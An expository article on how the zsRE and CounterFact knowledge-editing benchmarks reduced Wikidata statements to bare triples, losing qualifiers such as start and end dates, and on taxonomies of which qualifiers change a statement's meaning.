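# How knowledge-editing benchmarks drop the qualifiers of Wikidata statements

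## Wikidata statements, triples and edits to a language model

Knowledge editing means changing one fact that a language model has learned, without retraining the whole model. Researchers compare editing methods on benchmarks, which are collections of facts to change and questions that check the result. The two most common benchmarks, zsRE and CounterFact, reduce every fact to a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "United Kingdom, head of government, Andy Burnham". Both draw their facts indirectly from Wikidata, a public database in which many entries have further details called qualifiers, such as the day a prime minister took office or the degree a student earned at a university. The benchmarks omit these qualifiers. How much that matters depends on what a qualifier does in Wikidata and what an edit should achieve.

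### The parts of a statement

Wikidata is a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. It opened in October 2012 under the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. Volunteers and their bots add the data, and by October 2026 it held more than 123 million entities. Anyone may copy the data for any purpose, which partly explains its popularity with machine-learning researchers.

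Wikidata records information as statements. In the statement for Liz Truss's seven weeks as British prime minister, the subject is the United Kingdom, the property is "head of government" and the value is Liz Truss. Together these form the main triple. Two qualifiers, "start time: 6 September 2022" and "end time: 25 October 2022", apply to the whole triple because they date Truss's time as head of the UK government. A statement should also have at least one reference, which gives the contributor's source for the claim. Like qualifiers, references consist of property-value pairs, but they describe the evidence for the claim and don't change its content. Every statement also has a rank, which is normal by default, preferred for the most current or best-supported value, and deprecated for a value that contributors know to be wrong.

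Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, write a statement as

(s, p, v)[q1: v1, ..., qn: vn]

where s is the subject, p the property, v the value, and each q: v inside the square brackets a qualifying pair. The Truss statement becomes

(United Kingdom, head of government, Liz Truss)[start time: 6 September 2022, end time: 25 October 2022]

The notation does not include references or rank. Falquet and Aljalbout also use "qualifier" for the property q alone, whereas here it means the whole pair. A statement can have any number of pairs, and the same q can occur several times with different values. On 1 January 2025, about a fifth of Wikidata's 1.62 billion statements had at least one qualifier.

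One of their examples is the actor George C. Scott, who married the actress Colleen Dewhurst in 1960 and divorced her in 1965. The two married again in 1967 and divorced again in 1972. Wikidata can record the two marriages as statements with the same subject, property and value, which differ only in their dates. Without the qualifiers, both statements become the same triple.

### Rank and the direct triple

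Wikidata publishes its contents in RDF (Resource Description Framework), a web standard that expresses all data as triples. A triple has no fourth slot for a date, so the export needs a workaround. *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations*, by Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues, illustrates it with the footballer Lionel Messi. One link connects Messi directly to Argentina under the property "country of citizenship". Another connects Messi to an intermediate node, which stands for the statement itself and has its own identifier. Separate links connect this node to Argentina, the start time and the rank. Knowledge-graph researchers call this technique reification, and there are several alternatives to it.

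The straight link is the direct triple. Software that reads only direct triples gets a much simpler graph, and never sees the intermediate nodes or anything attached to them. (Even the longer route can lose a little. Messi's start time appears in the illustration as 1 January 1987, though his birthday is in June. Wikidata stores a separate mark for dates that are precise only to the year, and the short form of the export omits the mark.)

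Rank decides which statements get a direct triple at all. For a given subject and property, the rule that Ferranti and colleagues state works like this:

- If any statement has the preferred rank, only the preferred statements yield direct triples.
- If none has it, every statement of normal rank does.
- Deprecated statements never do.

Wikidata calls the statements that pass "truthy", a slightly unfortunate word because true statements can be left out. Contributors leave a finished premiership at normal rank because it is not an error, and with its dates attached it remains true. But it drops out of the direct triples as soon as somebody marks the successor as preferred.

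Wikidata's own consistency checks give a rough indication of how useful a graph is without its qualifiers. Contributors can attach constraints to a property, and software flags the statements that break them. Ten of the thirteen constraint types that Ferranti and colleagues formalise inspect the data through direct triples alone. For instance, checking that a place of birth is a place doesn't require dates.

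The other three types need the full statements. One of them is the "single-value" constraint, under which a subject should have only one value for a property. Applied to bare triples, it would flag any country that had ever changed its leader. The constraint can therefore include a separator, a qualifier that distinguishes the values. Two statements (s, p, v)[Q] and (s, p, v')[Q'], where Q and Q' are their sets of qualifiers, then violate the constraint only if v and v' differ and no separator has different values in Q and Q'. With "start time" as the separator, an item can list both a prime minister who took office in 2019 and another who took office in 2022.

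### A country's leaders and a physicist's degrees

The United Kingdom has had five heads of government since July 2019. As full statements, they are:

- (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson)[start time: 24 July 2019, end time: 6 September 2022]
- (United Kingdom, head of government, Liz Truss)[start time: 6 September 2022, end time: 25 October 2022]
- (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak)[start time: 25 October 2022, end time: 5 July 2024]
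- (United Kingdom, head of government, Keir Starmer)[start time: 5 July 2024, end time: 20 July 2026]
- (United Kingdom, head of government, Andy Burnham)[start time: 20 July 2026]

Burnham's statement has no end time because he is still in office in December 2026. His start date comes from the government's biographical page, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* (2026), and matches the date on Downing Street's transcript, *Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister* (2026). Consecutive terms share a day, so on a handover day the dates alone match two people. Telling them apart would require the time of day. On 20 July, the speech went online at 11:51 and Burnham's page at 12:15. On every other day since 24 July 2019, the qualifiers identify exactly one person.

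By convention, contributors give the current holder the preferred rank. If they have done so here, the export contains a single direct triple for this property, (United Kingdom, head of government, Andy Burnham). If nobody has set the rank, the export contains direct triples for all five statements and for any earlier prime ministers on the item, and nothing in them distinguishes the sitting prime minister from the former ones. Falquet and Aljalbout analysed a copy of Wikidata from 1 January 2025, when Starmer was prime minister. A direct triple for him would conflict with one for the current holder, and neither would include a date to account for the difference.

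Albert Einstein's education has a different shape, because the values do not replace one another. Einstein studied at what is now ETH Zurich from 1896 to 1900 and left with a diploma for teaching mathematics and physics. His doctorate came from the University of Zurich, for a dissertation he submitted in 1905 while working at the patent office in Bern. With the details filled in from his biography, the two university statements are:

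- (Albert Einstein, educated at, ETH Zurich)[start time: 1896, end time: 1900, academic degree: teaching diploma]
- (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich)[academic degree: doctorate]

Papers on knowledge graphs sometimes describe the diploma as a bachelor's degree. His schools in Munich and Aarau can have separate statements under the same property, with no academic degree.

Rank does not help here. There is no reason to prefer one university to the other, so both statements have normal rank and yield direct triples, which stay true permanently. However, the triples omit which degree came from which institution. They also use the same "educated at" for four years as a student and for a dissertation sent in from another city.

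### Changing a fact inside a model

A language model is a neural network whose weights, often billions of numbers, determine how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. It contains no table of facts, and a fact shows up in it only as a tendency to finish a sentence one way. After "The head of government of the United Kingdom is", a model whose training text ends in 2025 will probably continue with "Keir Starmer". Developers could train it further on a large body of newer text, but that is slow and expensive, and may change much of its other behavior. Knowledge editing is meant to make a narrower change, so that the model answers "Andy Burnham" however someone words the question, and otherwise behaves as before.

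The instruction for such a change is an edit request, written (s, r, o → o\*). Papers on editing speak of a relation r and an object o where Wikidata has a property and a value. The request contains the subject, the relation, the old object and the new object o\*, and in this case it is

(United Kingdom, head of government, Keir Starmer → Andy Burnham)

A template turns the subject and relation into a prompt, usually an unfinished sentence or a question. Benchmark builders often choose a false object as the new one because a model is unlikely to have learned it in training. If the model gives that object after the edit, the edit is more clearly the cause.

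Editing methods fall into several families. Fine-tuning continues training on the new fact, often with a limit on how much the weights can change. Locate-and-edit methods, the best known of which is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), identify the layers that seem to supply the fact and calculate a small change to their weights. Meta-learning methods such as MEND train a second, smaller network to convert the training signal from a single example into a targeted update to the model's weights. Memory-based methods such as SERAC leave the original weights unchanged and store the edits outside the model, where the system checks them when a question seems to concern one of them. In-context editing puts the new fact into the prompt.

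These families differ in how easily they could use a qualifier. In-context editing accepts any sentence, so "Andy Burnham became head of government on 20 July 2026" is no harder for it than the same sentence without the date. ROME is tied more closely to the triple, because it takes the network's internal representation at the end of the subject's name and solves for a weight change that makes o\* the likely continuation. But the standard request has no slot for a date, so no method receives one.

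Three scores are standard. Write f(x) for the model's answer to a prompt x before the edit and f'(x) for its answer afterwards.

| Score | Prompts | Condition for success | Example after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy, or reliability | The edited prompt x | f'(x) = o\* | "The head of government of the United Kingdom is" gives Burnham |
| Generalisation | Paraphrases of x | f'(x) = o\* | "Who leads the British government?" gives Burnham |
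| Specificity, or locality | Prompts about other subjects | f'(x) = f(x) | "Who is Canada's head of government?" gives the same answer as before |

Researchers average each score over many edits, often thousands. They need all three scores because each is easy to satisfy alone. A model that answered "Andy Burnham" to every question would have perfect efficacy and generalisation but very poor specificity. An edit that changed nothing would have perfect specificity.

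Some benchmarks use a more lenient condition, which only compares the probabilities of the new and old objects. An edit counts as effective if P'(o\* | x) > P'(o | x), that is, if the edited model assigns the new object a higher probability than the old one after the prompt. For example, an edit passes if Burnham has a probability of 2 per cent after the prompt and Starmer 1 per cent, even though the model would most likely give neither answer. For prompts about other subjects, the correct object has to stay more probable than o\*.

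Suppose the edit from Starmer to Burnham passes every test, including those with strict conditions. The request gave only a country, a relation and two names. It did not include the date Burnham took over or say that Starmer's two years in office remain part of the record. Similarly, a request to replace the University of Zurich in Einstein's education with another university would not specify whether his doctorate should also move to the new one. What does an editor, whether a method or the person running it, need to know beyond the triple?

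## How zsRE and CounterFact turned statements into triples

An editor needs at least whatever a statement records besides its main triple, but neither benchmark can supply it. zsRE began as training data for software that extracts facts from text, and CounterFact grew out of a test of whether language models answer consistently. At each step, researchers further simplified data that an earlier group had already simplified for its own purpose. Most of these simplifications made sense at the time, since nobody was yet asking which of two prime ministers a model should name.

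### Merged values and matched sentences

The history of zsRE starts with WikiReading, a dataset that Hewlett, Lacoste and colleagues (2016) built at Google to train neural networks to read. The network receives a Wikipedia article and the name of a property, such as "country", and has to produce the property's value in Wikidata. The dataset has about 18.6 million such tasks, covering 867 properties. *WIKIREADING* describes a Wikidata statement as a property and a value attached to an item, for example (country, France) for Paris, and does not mention qualifiers or ranks.

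They then merged all statements with the same item and property into one triple, whose last member is a set:

(s, p, v1)[Q1], ..., (s, p, vn)[Qn] → (s, p, {v1, ..., vn})

Applying this to the British statements since 2019 gives the United Kingdom an unordered set of five heads of government. A set is correct for properties whose values all hold at the same time. One of the printed examples is Canada, which lies next to the Atlantic, Arctic and Pacific oceans.

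Dates remain when they are a statement's main value. Another example pairs the television series *Breaking Bad* with the property "start time" and the answer "20 January 2008". When the same property is attached to somebody's term of office, it is a qualifier, so it is dropped.

*Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) turned this material into zsRE. Relation extraction means finding facts of a given kind in text, and "zero-shot" means the software had no training examples of that kind. The paper expressed each relation as a question, so that a program able to answer questions about a text could handle a new relation once someone wrote a question for it.

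"Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension" matched each value in WikiReading to the first sentence of the article that contained both the entity and the value. Values that shared a sentence formed one answer set. Crowd workers then saw four sentences, with the entity replaced by x and the answers underlined, and wrote a question about x that those answers would fit. Other workers answered the questions using new sentences, and a template was kept only if at least six out of ten answers were correct. This left 1,192 templates for 120 relations, at a cost of roughly $1,250. Filling in the entities produced more than 30 million examples.

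The method took little work because one template serves every fact with the same relation. But sharing a template also limits what a question can contain. For example, "Who is x married to?" has only one slot, for the person, so it can't include a year.

The sentence accompanying the question often supplied the missing detail. One of Levy and colleagues' examples asks who Angela Merkel is married to, and its sentence calls Joachim Sauer her "second and current husband". "Second" reveals an earlier marriage (to Ulrich Merkel, until 1982) and "current" rules out an end date, so the phrase tells a reader roughly what a pair of qualifiers would. Another example asks "What is Albert Einstein's alma mater?", and its sentence says that the University of Zurich awarded him a PhD, which restores the academic degree that the merged triple had lost.

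ETH Zurich is not an answer in that example because the sentence does not mention it. If another sentence in the article mentions it, the procedure creates a second example with the same question and ETH Zurich as the answer. Each example is correct for its own sentence, but mostly by luck, because the matching rule takes the first sentence containing both names, whatever else it contains.

### zsRE without its sentences

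De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, made zsRE a benchmark for editing. They had trained a second network to predict the weight change for an edit, and needed questions that a model would answer from memory. They therefore removed the sentence and gave the model only the question, a set-up known as closed-book question answering. They say this emphasises knowledge acquired in pre-training, which is a good reason, since copying the answer from a sentence shows nothing about what a model's weights contain. They do not discuss what else the sentence had contributed.

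They chose zsRE partly for its human-written paraphrases, which show whether an edit carries over to other wordings. But the crowd workers had written those questions to fit particular sentences. Three of the templates for "spouse" are:

- Who is x's spouse?
- Who did x marry?
- Who is x married to?

All three questions have the same answer when they are read with the sentence about Sauer. Without that sentence, Ulrich Merkel is also a correct answer to "Who did Angela Merkel marry?" but not to "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" Questions that were interchangeable in the reading task are therefore no longer quite paraphrases.

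De Cao and colleagues also re-split the data so that the same relations appear in training and testing. The task was therefore no longer zero-shot, though the name remained. The new split had 244,173 training and 27,644 validation examples, including all paraphrases.

They chose the new object o\* from the model's own predictions, using beam search, a procedure that keeps several of the most probable answers as a model generates text and returns them in order. The first answer was the one to replace, and any of the others could serve as the replacement. They wanted plausible substitutes. For example, a new head of state should be a person, not a random string. They acknowledge that choosing answers to which the model already gives a high probability does not guarantee this, but such answers are usually plausible.

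As a result, neither the old nor the new object has to come from Wikidata. The model they edited, a fine-tuned BART, gave the reference answer to only 22.1 per cent of the questions, so most edits started from a wrong answer. In their illustration, the model names "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and the edit changes this to "Windhoek". If a question has several true answers, a lower-ranked guess may well be one of them.

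*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the meta-learning method MEND, made a further change by pairing each edit with a randomly chosen and almost certainly unrelated question to test specificity. Its example is the British prime minister. A model trained in 2019 might rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson, so the edit supplies Johnson, the paraphrase is "Who is the UK PM?", and the unrelated question is which team Messi plays for. Both facts are temporary, and Messi had left Barcelona for Paris two months before the paper appeared. This hardly matters for the unrelated question, because the test only compares the model's output before and after the edit.

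The paper that introduced ROME and CounterFact, by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, also includes a test on zsRE. They used the same division of the data as Mitchell and colleagues and took 10,000 records. In this version the new object is the true answer from the dataset. By their account, the fact and its paraphrase were already in zsRE, and Mitchell and colleagues added only the unrelated question. Nobody put any context back. The record that they print concerns a Swiss tank:

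| Field | Content | Role in the test |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Panzer 58 | The entity in the question |
| `src` | What year was Panzer 58 commissioned? | Prompt for the edit |
| `rephrase` | What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58? | Generalisation |
| `answers` | 1958 | New object o\* |
| `loc` | When did the wave hill walk off end | Specificity |
| `loc_ans` | 16 August 1975 | Reference answer to `loc` |

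The Wave Hill walk-off was a strike by Aboriginal stockmen in Australia. Both answers are dates, but as with *Breaking Bad*, that is because someone wanted a date as the answer. The record has no old object, relation name or Wikidata identifier. The `answers` field is still a list, so it could hold every correct answer, but here it holds only one.

### The export behind CounterFact

CounterFact derives from *T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018), which aligned text from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles with Wikidata triples. For every pair of entities in a sentence, or for the article's subject and any entity in a sentence, the software checked whether Wikidata had a triple connecting the two. This produced 11 million aligned triples for 3.09 million articles.

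Elsahar and colleagues say they took their triples from the "truthy" dump of Wikidata, which had 144 million triples and which a footnote dates to 3 May 2017. This dump is the export of direct triples, which have no qualifiers, and it includes statements according to their rank. The T-REx software therefore never received the qualifiers, and the paper doesn't mention them. A sample record on Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues' project page, *T-REx*, supports the conclusion that the source was this export. The record gives Catalan as the official language of Andorra, and the address of the relation contains "prop/direct", the form that Wikidata uses for direct triples.

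The T-REx code also has instructions for an older simplified export, from August 2016, that leaves out every statement with a qualifier. A dataset built on that export would have been smaller, with hardly any prime ministers, but few of its facts would have depended on a missing date to be true. The truthy export is riskier because it keeps the triple and drops the qualifiers.

T-REx still had sentences alongside its triples, as zsRE did at the same stage. One of its examples is a short text about David Bowie, "an English singer, who later on worked as an actor". The software extracts (David Bowie, occupation, actor), and "later on" remains only in the text. Crowd workers checked 2,600 alignments and found the best of three methods 97.8 per cent accurate. They judged whether the text states the triple, not whether the triple keeps everything the text states about the fact.

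The next step was LAMA, which Fabio Petroni and colleagues published in 2019, and it dropped the sentences. LAMA tests what a language model knows by having it fill in a blank. It covers 41 relations from T-REx, with one template for each, such as "[X] was born in [Y]". The model sees the subject and the template and must supply the object.

### One object for each subject

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) studied how often a model completes one template correctly but fails on another with the same meaning. A consistent model should give the same network for "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". They built ParaRel, which extends LAMA's templates to 328 paraphrases. It covers 38 of the 41 relations, because they judged three too poorly defined or too mixed.

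They also kept only triples whose object was a single token (one vocabulary entry) in every model they tested, which left 26,813 triples. They did this to compare models fairly, but it also restricts the kinds of fact that remain. The filter keeps "Ankara" and "Microsoft" but removes full names like "Liz Truss", so the edit from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham could not come from this material.

Two different answers are inconsistent only if they can't both be true. Elazar and colleagues therefore divided the relations into two groups. They treated 31 as many-to-one (N-1), meaning that many subjects can share an object but each subject has only one. A model that gives two birthplaces for the same person contradicts itself. The other seven are many-to-many (N-M). Their example is "shares border with", where a model asked about Greece could answer Albania to one wording and Bulgaria to another,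 and both would be right. They left these seven out of the consistency score and separately measured how often the model gave the same answer to different wordings.

This filter is the only step in the history of either benchmark at which someone sorted relations by whether the subject and relation determine the object. Its condition is that

(s, r, o) and (s, r, o') together imply o = o'

The implication does not include time. For a relation like "head of government", it holds only between objects at the same moment. The truthy export can hide this because, when only the present value has the preferred rank, a relation with a long history appears to have one object per subject.

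Some labels fail even when the facts have not changed over time. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, searched ParaRel's many-to-one data for subjects that occur more than once under a relation. "Official language" had 280 duplicates among 900 entries, and they dropped the relation because many countries have several official languages at once. No other relation had duplicates in more than 10 per cent of its entries. One duplicated subject was the SNES-CD, a games console that Nintendo and Sony developed together, with a separate triple naming each company as its producer. The cleaned version has 30 relations and 21,830 triples, down from 23,097 triples. Apart from the 900 entries for official language, they removed only about 370 triples.

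That small number may be an undercount, because a search for duplicates can find a problem only when the data include at least two objects for a subject. It would miss a company that moved its headquarters if the export contained only the new address, or a scientist who worked in two fields if the data listed only one. Hagström and colleagues keep "field of work" among the many-to-one relations. Whether the filter is enough to give an edit a definite answer depends on the relation and the purpose of the edit.

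### How CounterFact builds a record

Meng and colleagues derived each CounterFact record from an entry in ParaRel. CounterFact has 21,919 records, with an average of 645 per relation, which works out at 34 relations. ParaRel has 38 relations, seven of them many-to-many. Even if the four missing from CounterFact were all many-to-many, the other three would still be included, so CounterFact is not restricted to many-to-one relations.

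One of these must be "twin city", since Meng and colleagues print an edit that makes Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, and a city can have any number of twins. By meaning alone, "musical genre" and "field of work" belong in the same group, and both appear in the printed examples. But ParaRel classifies "field of work" as many-to-one, so the official labels don't always match a relation's ordinary meaning.

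To build a record, Meng and colleagues start from a triple (s, r, o). ParaRel supplies a set of templates T(r) for the relation, and the possible prompts are

P(s, r) = {t with s filled in, for each t in T(r)}

One prompt is used for the edit, and two others test generalisation. All three depend only on the subject s and relation r, so statements that share both get the same prompts even if their objects or qualifiers differ. The templates have no slot for a separator, the kind of qualifier that Wikidata's single-value check uses to distinguish multiple values of the same property.

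The new object o\* comes from a weighted sample of the objects that ParaRel lists under the same relation, so a city replaces a city, for example. This guarantees a matching type more firmly than beam search could. The new fact is meant to be false, and when a relation has only one object per subject, any other object makes it false. But a city can have several twin cities, so the sample could in principle return a real one, and the published procedure includes no check for this.

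Meng and colleagues put most of their effort into specificity. On zsRE, the unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2 per cent on the unrelated questions, and every edited version scored between 23.2 and 24.9. The test could hardly distinguish a careful method from a clumsy one, because a random question is too remote from the edit. They expected damage closer by, among subjects that resemble the edited one. So they went back to Wikidata and searched for other subjects with the same relation and the same true object:

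E = {s' : (s', r, o) is in Wikidata}

If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, E might contain the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. Filling those subjects into the relation's templates gives a pool of prompts, and ten sampled from this pool are the neighbourhood prompts. The edited model passes a neighbourhood prompt if it still gives Paris a higher probability than Rome.

This query was the last occasion on which the qualifiers were within reach. Wikidata's query language, SPARQL, works directly on the graph. For institutions with headquarters in Ankara, the simplest search has one line, which reads direct triples:

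```
?s wdt:P159 wd:Q3640 .
```

Here P159 is "headquarters location" and Q3640 is Ankara. A search that follows the longer route through the statement, and excludes those with an end time, takes three:

```
?s p:P159 ?statement .
?statement ps:P159 wd:Q3640 .
FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?statement pq:P582 ?end }
```

Meng and colleagues describe their search only as the pattern (s', r, o), with no condition on dates. Under the one-line version, whether an institution that has left Ankara still counts depends only on the ranks. The two halves of a record also date from several years apart, since the main triple goes back to the May 2017 export and the neighbours come from a query that Meng and colleagues ran for their own dataset.

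Record 1067 shows how the parts fit together. It moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow.

| Field | Content | Role in the test |
|---|---|---|
| `pararel_idx` | 21136 | Number of the ParaRel entry |
| `prompt` | The headquarters of {} is in | Template for the edit |
| `entity` | Gazi University | Subject s |
| `relation_id` | P159 | Relation r |
| `target_true` | Ankara (Q3640) | Old object o |
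| `target_new` | Glasgow (Q4093) | New object o\* |
| `paraphrase_prompts` | Two, including "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Generalisation |
| `neighborhood_prompts` | Ten, including "TRT Avaz is based in" | Specificity |
| `generation_prompts` | Ten, including "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating" | Longer text that should agree with the edit |

The ten neighbourhood prompts cover nine institutions, because Agricultural Bank appears twice. The others include the Turkish Red Crescent, the national intelligence agency and two football clubs. Records with the same relation and old object can also share prompts. Ten prompts per record would make 219,190, but the dataset's total is 82,650, presumably because distinct prompts are counted only once.

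Meng and colleagues note in one place that their prompts lack context. Record 1178 has the musician Frank Jakobsen "play pastoral", and they write that Wikidata makes clear this means pastoral music, but the prompts do not. After the edit with ROME, GPT-2 XL wrote about pastoral landscapes and novels, and a larger model, GPT-J, described Jakobsen grazing livestock. ParaRel had earlier removed non-musical genres such as "satire" from this relation to suit its templates, so the relation was restricted to music, but nothing in the wording showed this. The detail lost here is the object's identity rather than a qualifier, but it was lost in the same way, when a database entry became a word in a sentence.

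### Where each detail was lost

| Stage | What changed | What was lost | What the authors write about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiReading, Hewlett and colleagues | Merged statements with the same item and property | Qualifiers, ranks, identifiers | Describe a statement as a property and a value |
| zsRE, Levy and colleagues | Added a sentence and a question template | Values without a matching sentence; some context returned | Discuss the cost and quality of the questions |
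| zsRE for editing, De Cao and colleagues | Removed the sentence | The context that had returned | Want to test knowledge from pre-training |
| zsRE with MEND and ROME | Added an unrelated question; ROME's version uses the true answer as o\* | Nothing further | Meng and colleagues call its specificity score insensitive |
| T-REx, Elsahar and colleagues | Took direct triples and aligned them with text | Qualifiers and lower-ranked statements, already missing from the export | Name the export, without mentioning qualifiers |
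| LAMA | Replaced the text with one template per relation | The sentence | |
| ParaRel, Elazar and colleagues | Added paraphrases and sorted relations into N-1 and N-M | Objects longer than one token | Discuss several correct answers, but not dates |
| CounterFact, Meng and colleagues | Added false objects and neighbours | Nothing further from the main triple | Note that one set of prompts lacks context |

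The two benchmarks differ in how easily someone could trace a triple back to its Wikidata statement. A CounterFact record includes Wikidata's identifiers for the relation and both objects. It gives only a name for the subject, but its ParaRel number leads back to the original entry, which includes the subject's identifier. Hagström and colleagues needed those subject identifiers to explain that "Audi R8, produced by, Audi" occurs twice in ParaRel because one entry is about a racing prototype and the other about a sports car. Someone with all the identifiers could use a short query to retrieve the full statement and its qualifiers, unless contributors have since deleted it.

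For zsRE, the same job starts with guesswork, because WikiReading had already converted every item and property into plain text, and the Panzer 58 record contains only that text. Somebody would have to match the name to an item, infer from "commissioned" which property the question stands for, and find the statement with the value 1958. That is probably easy for a Swiss tank, but it would not be for a person with a common name and two spouses, and the record no longer includes the sentence that could have resolved the ambiguity.

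## Which qualifiers change what a statement says

Recovering a lost qualifier is worth the effort only if it affects whether the fact is true or how a question about it should be answered. The dates of Liz Truss's term matter because without them a reader could think she is still prime minister. A qualifier that puts a scientist third in an article's list of authors matters much less, since the scientist wrote the article either way. Anyone restoring qualifiers to a benchmark would need a way to sort them by whether they matter, and researchers have proposed several.

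### From two kinds of qualifier to four

Patel-Schneider (2018) separated additive qualifiers from contextual ones in *Contextualization via Qualifiers*. An additive qualifier supplies a detail, for example that Clark Gable's role in *Gone with the Wind* is Rhett Butler. A program that only needs the cast can safely ignore it. A contextual qualifier limits when or where the main triple is true, or how far to trust it. A program that ignores it may treat a false claim as true.

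Patel-Schneider thought contextual qualifiers made too much work for people using the data. To tell whether a fact holds today, a program has to know which of the fact's qualifiers are contextual and what each one implies. Wikidata already had more than 150 qualifiers, and contributors kept adding new ones. One remedy Patel-Schneider suggested was software that removes facts that don't hold in the user's context. The export of direct triples roughly does this for the present day, but it selects statements by rank rather than date.

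Falquet and Aljalbout started from this division. Falquet and Aljalbout then found qualifiers that do not restrict a fact to a context, but whose removal still changes its meaning. Their taxonomy therefore has four kinds:

| Kind | What the qualifier does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Limits the time, place or part for which the triple holds | (Dance of Time, creator, Jean-Baptiste Lepaute)[applies to part: clock] |
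| Epistemic | Marks the claim as uncertain or imprecise | (Cyrillic script, creator, Constantine of Preslav)[sourcing circumstances: hypothesis] |
| Structural | Completes a value that has several parts | (a star, apparent magnitude, its brightness)[astronomical filter: the wavelength band] |
| Additional | Adds detail without changing the meaning | (2001: A Space Odyssey, cast member, Keir Dullea)[character role: David Bowman] |

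A triple can mislead when it loses either a context qualifier or an epistemic one, but for different reasons. Truss was certainly prime minister but no longer is, whereas Constantine may never have created the Cyrillic script. In *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records*, Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues treated uncertain and time-limited claims as one group. Daniel Hernández, who reviewed the paper, objected that a fact limited to a period isn't necessarily incomplete. His example was Gabriel Boric, then president of Chile, whose term has since ended. The distinction matters for testing a model because start and end dates determine the right answer for any given day, while the answer to a claim marked "hypothesis" is uncertain whatever the date.

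Structural qualifiers accompany values that make little sense alone. A gene's starting position doesn't identify a location unless the chromosome is given, and a boiling point depends on the pressure. Falquet and Aljalbout also apply the term to qualifiers that Wikidata uses to define its own lists, categories and constraints.

In this scheme, start dates are context qualifiers and roles are additional qualifiers. Location qualifiers can be either. "Valid in place" limits a fact to a region, and Falquet and Aljalbout interpret "country" the same way when it qualifies "distributed by" or "headquarters location". When "country" qualifies a place of birth, it only repeats what the town's entry should already record. They found this redundant use on 16,191 items. Classifying a qualifier therefore sometimes requires knowing which property it qualifies.

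Wikidata has a class, *restrictive qualifier*, for qualifiers that should not be dropped. The MaRDI portal's copy of the entry (Q161363) defines a restrictive qualifier as one that narrows or changes what the subject refers to, and without which the statement "may be inaccurate or meaningless". The entry's other names for the class include "necessary qualifier" and "identifying qualifier". Inaccuracy, lack of meaning and failure to identify something are different problems, so the class is broader than Falquet and Aljalbout's context kind.

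Wikidata's guidance is inconsistent about whether statements need their qualifiers. A query tutorial, *Statements with Qualifiers*, advises that a statement should still be useful without its qualifier, which only adds information. Its next example searches for the publication dates of the nine *Star Wars* films and returns 32 results, presumably because a film can open on different dates in different countries. But according to the help page *Help:Property constraints portal/Required qualifiers*, some properties do need qualifiers. For instance, a "head of state" statement should always have a start time.

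### How many qualifiers restrict a fact

From their January 2025 copy of Wikidata, Falquet and Aljalbout left out the example statements that document how to use each property, because these would make every property a qualifier. They also excluded properties that Wikidata's rules don't allow as qualifiers. This left 1,357, which they ranked by multiplying two numbers. Frequency, F(q), is the number of statements with the qualifier q. Diversity measures how evenly contributors use it across different properties:

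D(q) = exp(−Σ w(p, q) ln w(p, q))

Here w(p, q) is the weight of property p among all the properties that q qualifies, and the sum runs over those properties. A qualifier spread evenly over n properties has a diversity of n. At first they based the weights on raw counts, which gave "series ordinal", the qualifier for a position in a sequence, a diversity of only 2.03 because most of its uses are in lists of authors. When they instead based the weights on the share of each property's statements that have the qualifier, the diversity of "series ordinal" rose to 57.64.

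They classified the 300 highest-ranked qualifiers by reading each one's description and checking which properties it most often accompanies. They needed the second step because only 148 of the 300 descriptions explain how to use the property as a qualifier.

Qualifiers appeared on 331.6 million statements, or 20.4 per cent of the total. Patel-Schneider had written that "many, perhaps most" uses of qualifiers restrict the underlying fact. Falquet and Aljalbout put context qualifiers at less than 10 per cent of all qualifier uses, and concluded that their study tends to refute Patel-Schneider's claim.

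Their paper gives the total number of qualifier uses as 96,281,446. This is certainly wrong, because "series ordinal" alone qualifies 148,015,200 statements of one property, "author name string". The total should be at least 331.6 million, the number of qualified statements, since each has at least one qualifier. Their claim that the top 300 qualifiers cover 99.6 per cent of uses depends on the misprinted total, so it is safer not to rely on it.

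The figure of less than 10 per cent probably holds. *Handling Wikidata Qualifiers in Reasoning* (Aljalbout, Falquet and Buchs, 2023) reports that in February 2022 Wikidata had 20.3 million uses of the three main time qualifiers ("point in time", "start time" and "end time"). These alone would be 21 per cent of 96.3 million, so the later paper can hardly have calculated its share from that total. All eight context qualifiers in the 2022 table add up to 23.7 million uses, which is 7 per cent of 331.6 million. Their use would have had to grow by 40 per cent in three years to reach 10 per cent of even this minimum total.

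Context qualifiers make up 11.5 per cent of the uses listed in the same table, but 49.5 per cent without "series ordinal". The table omits specialised qualifiers such as "astronomical filter", so both shares would be lower for all of Wikidata. But Patel-Schneider's impression was reasonable for someone thinking about people and offices rather than the author lists of scientific articles.

The two sides also define their categories differently. Patel-Schneider's contextual qualifiers include those that express confidence, which Falquet and Aljalbout classify as epistemic. Neither kind includes structural qualifiers, although removing one also changes the meaning. Two structural qualifiers, "astronomical filter" and "catalog", appear in 33.1 million and 24.1 million statements, together about 17 per cent of all qualified statements. The share of qualifiers that cannot be removed without changing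 the meaning is therefore well above 10 per cent.

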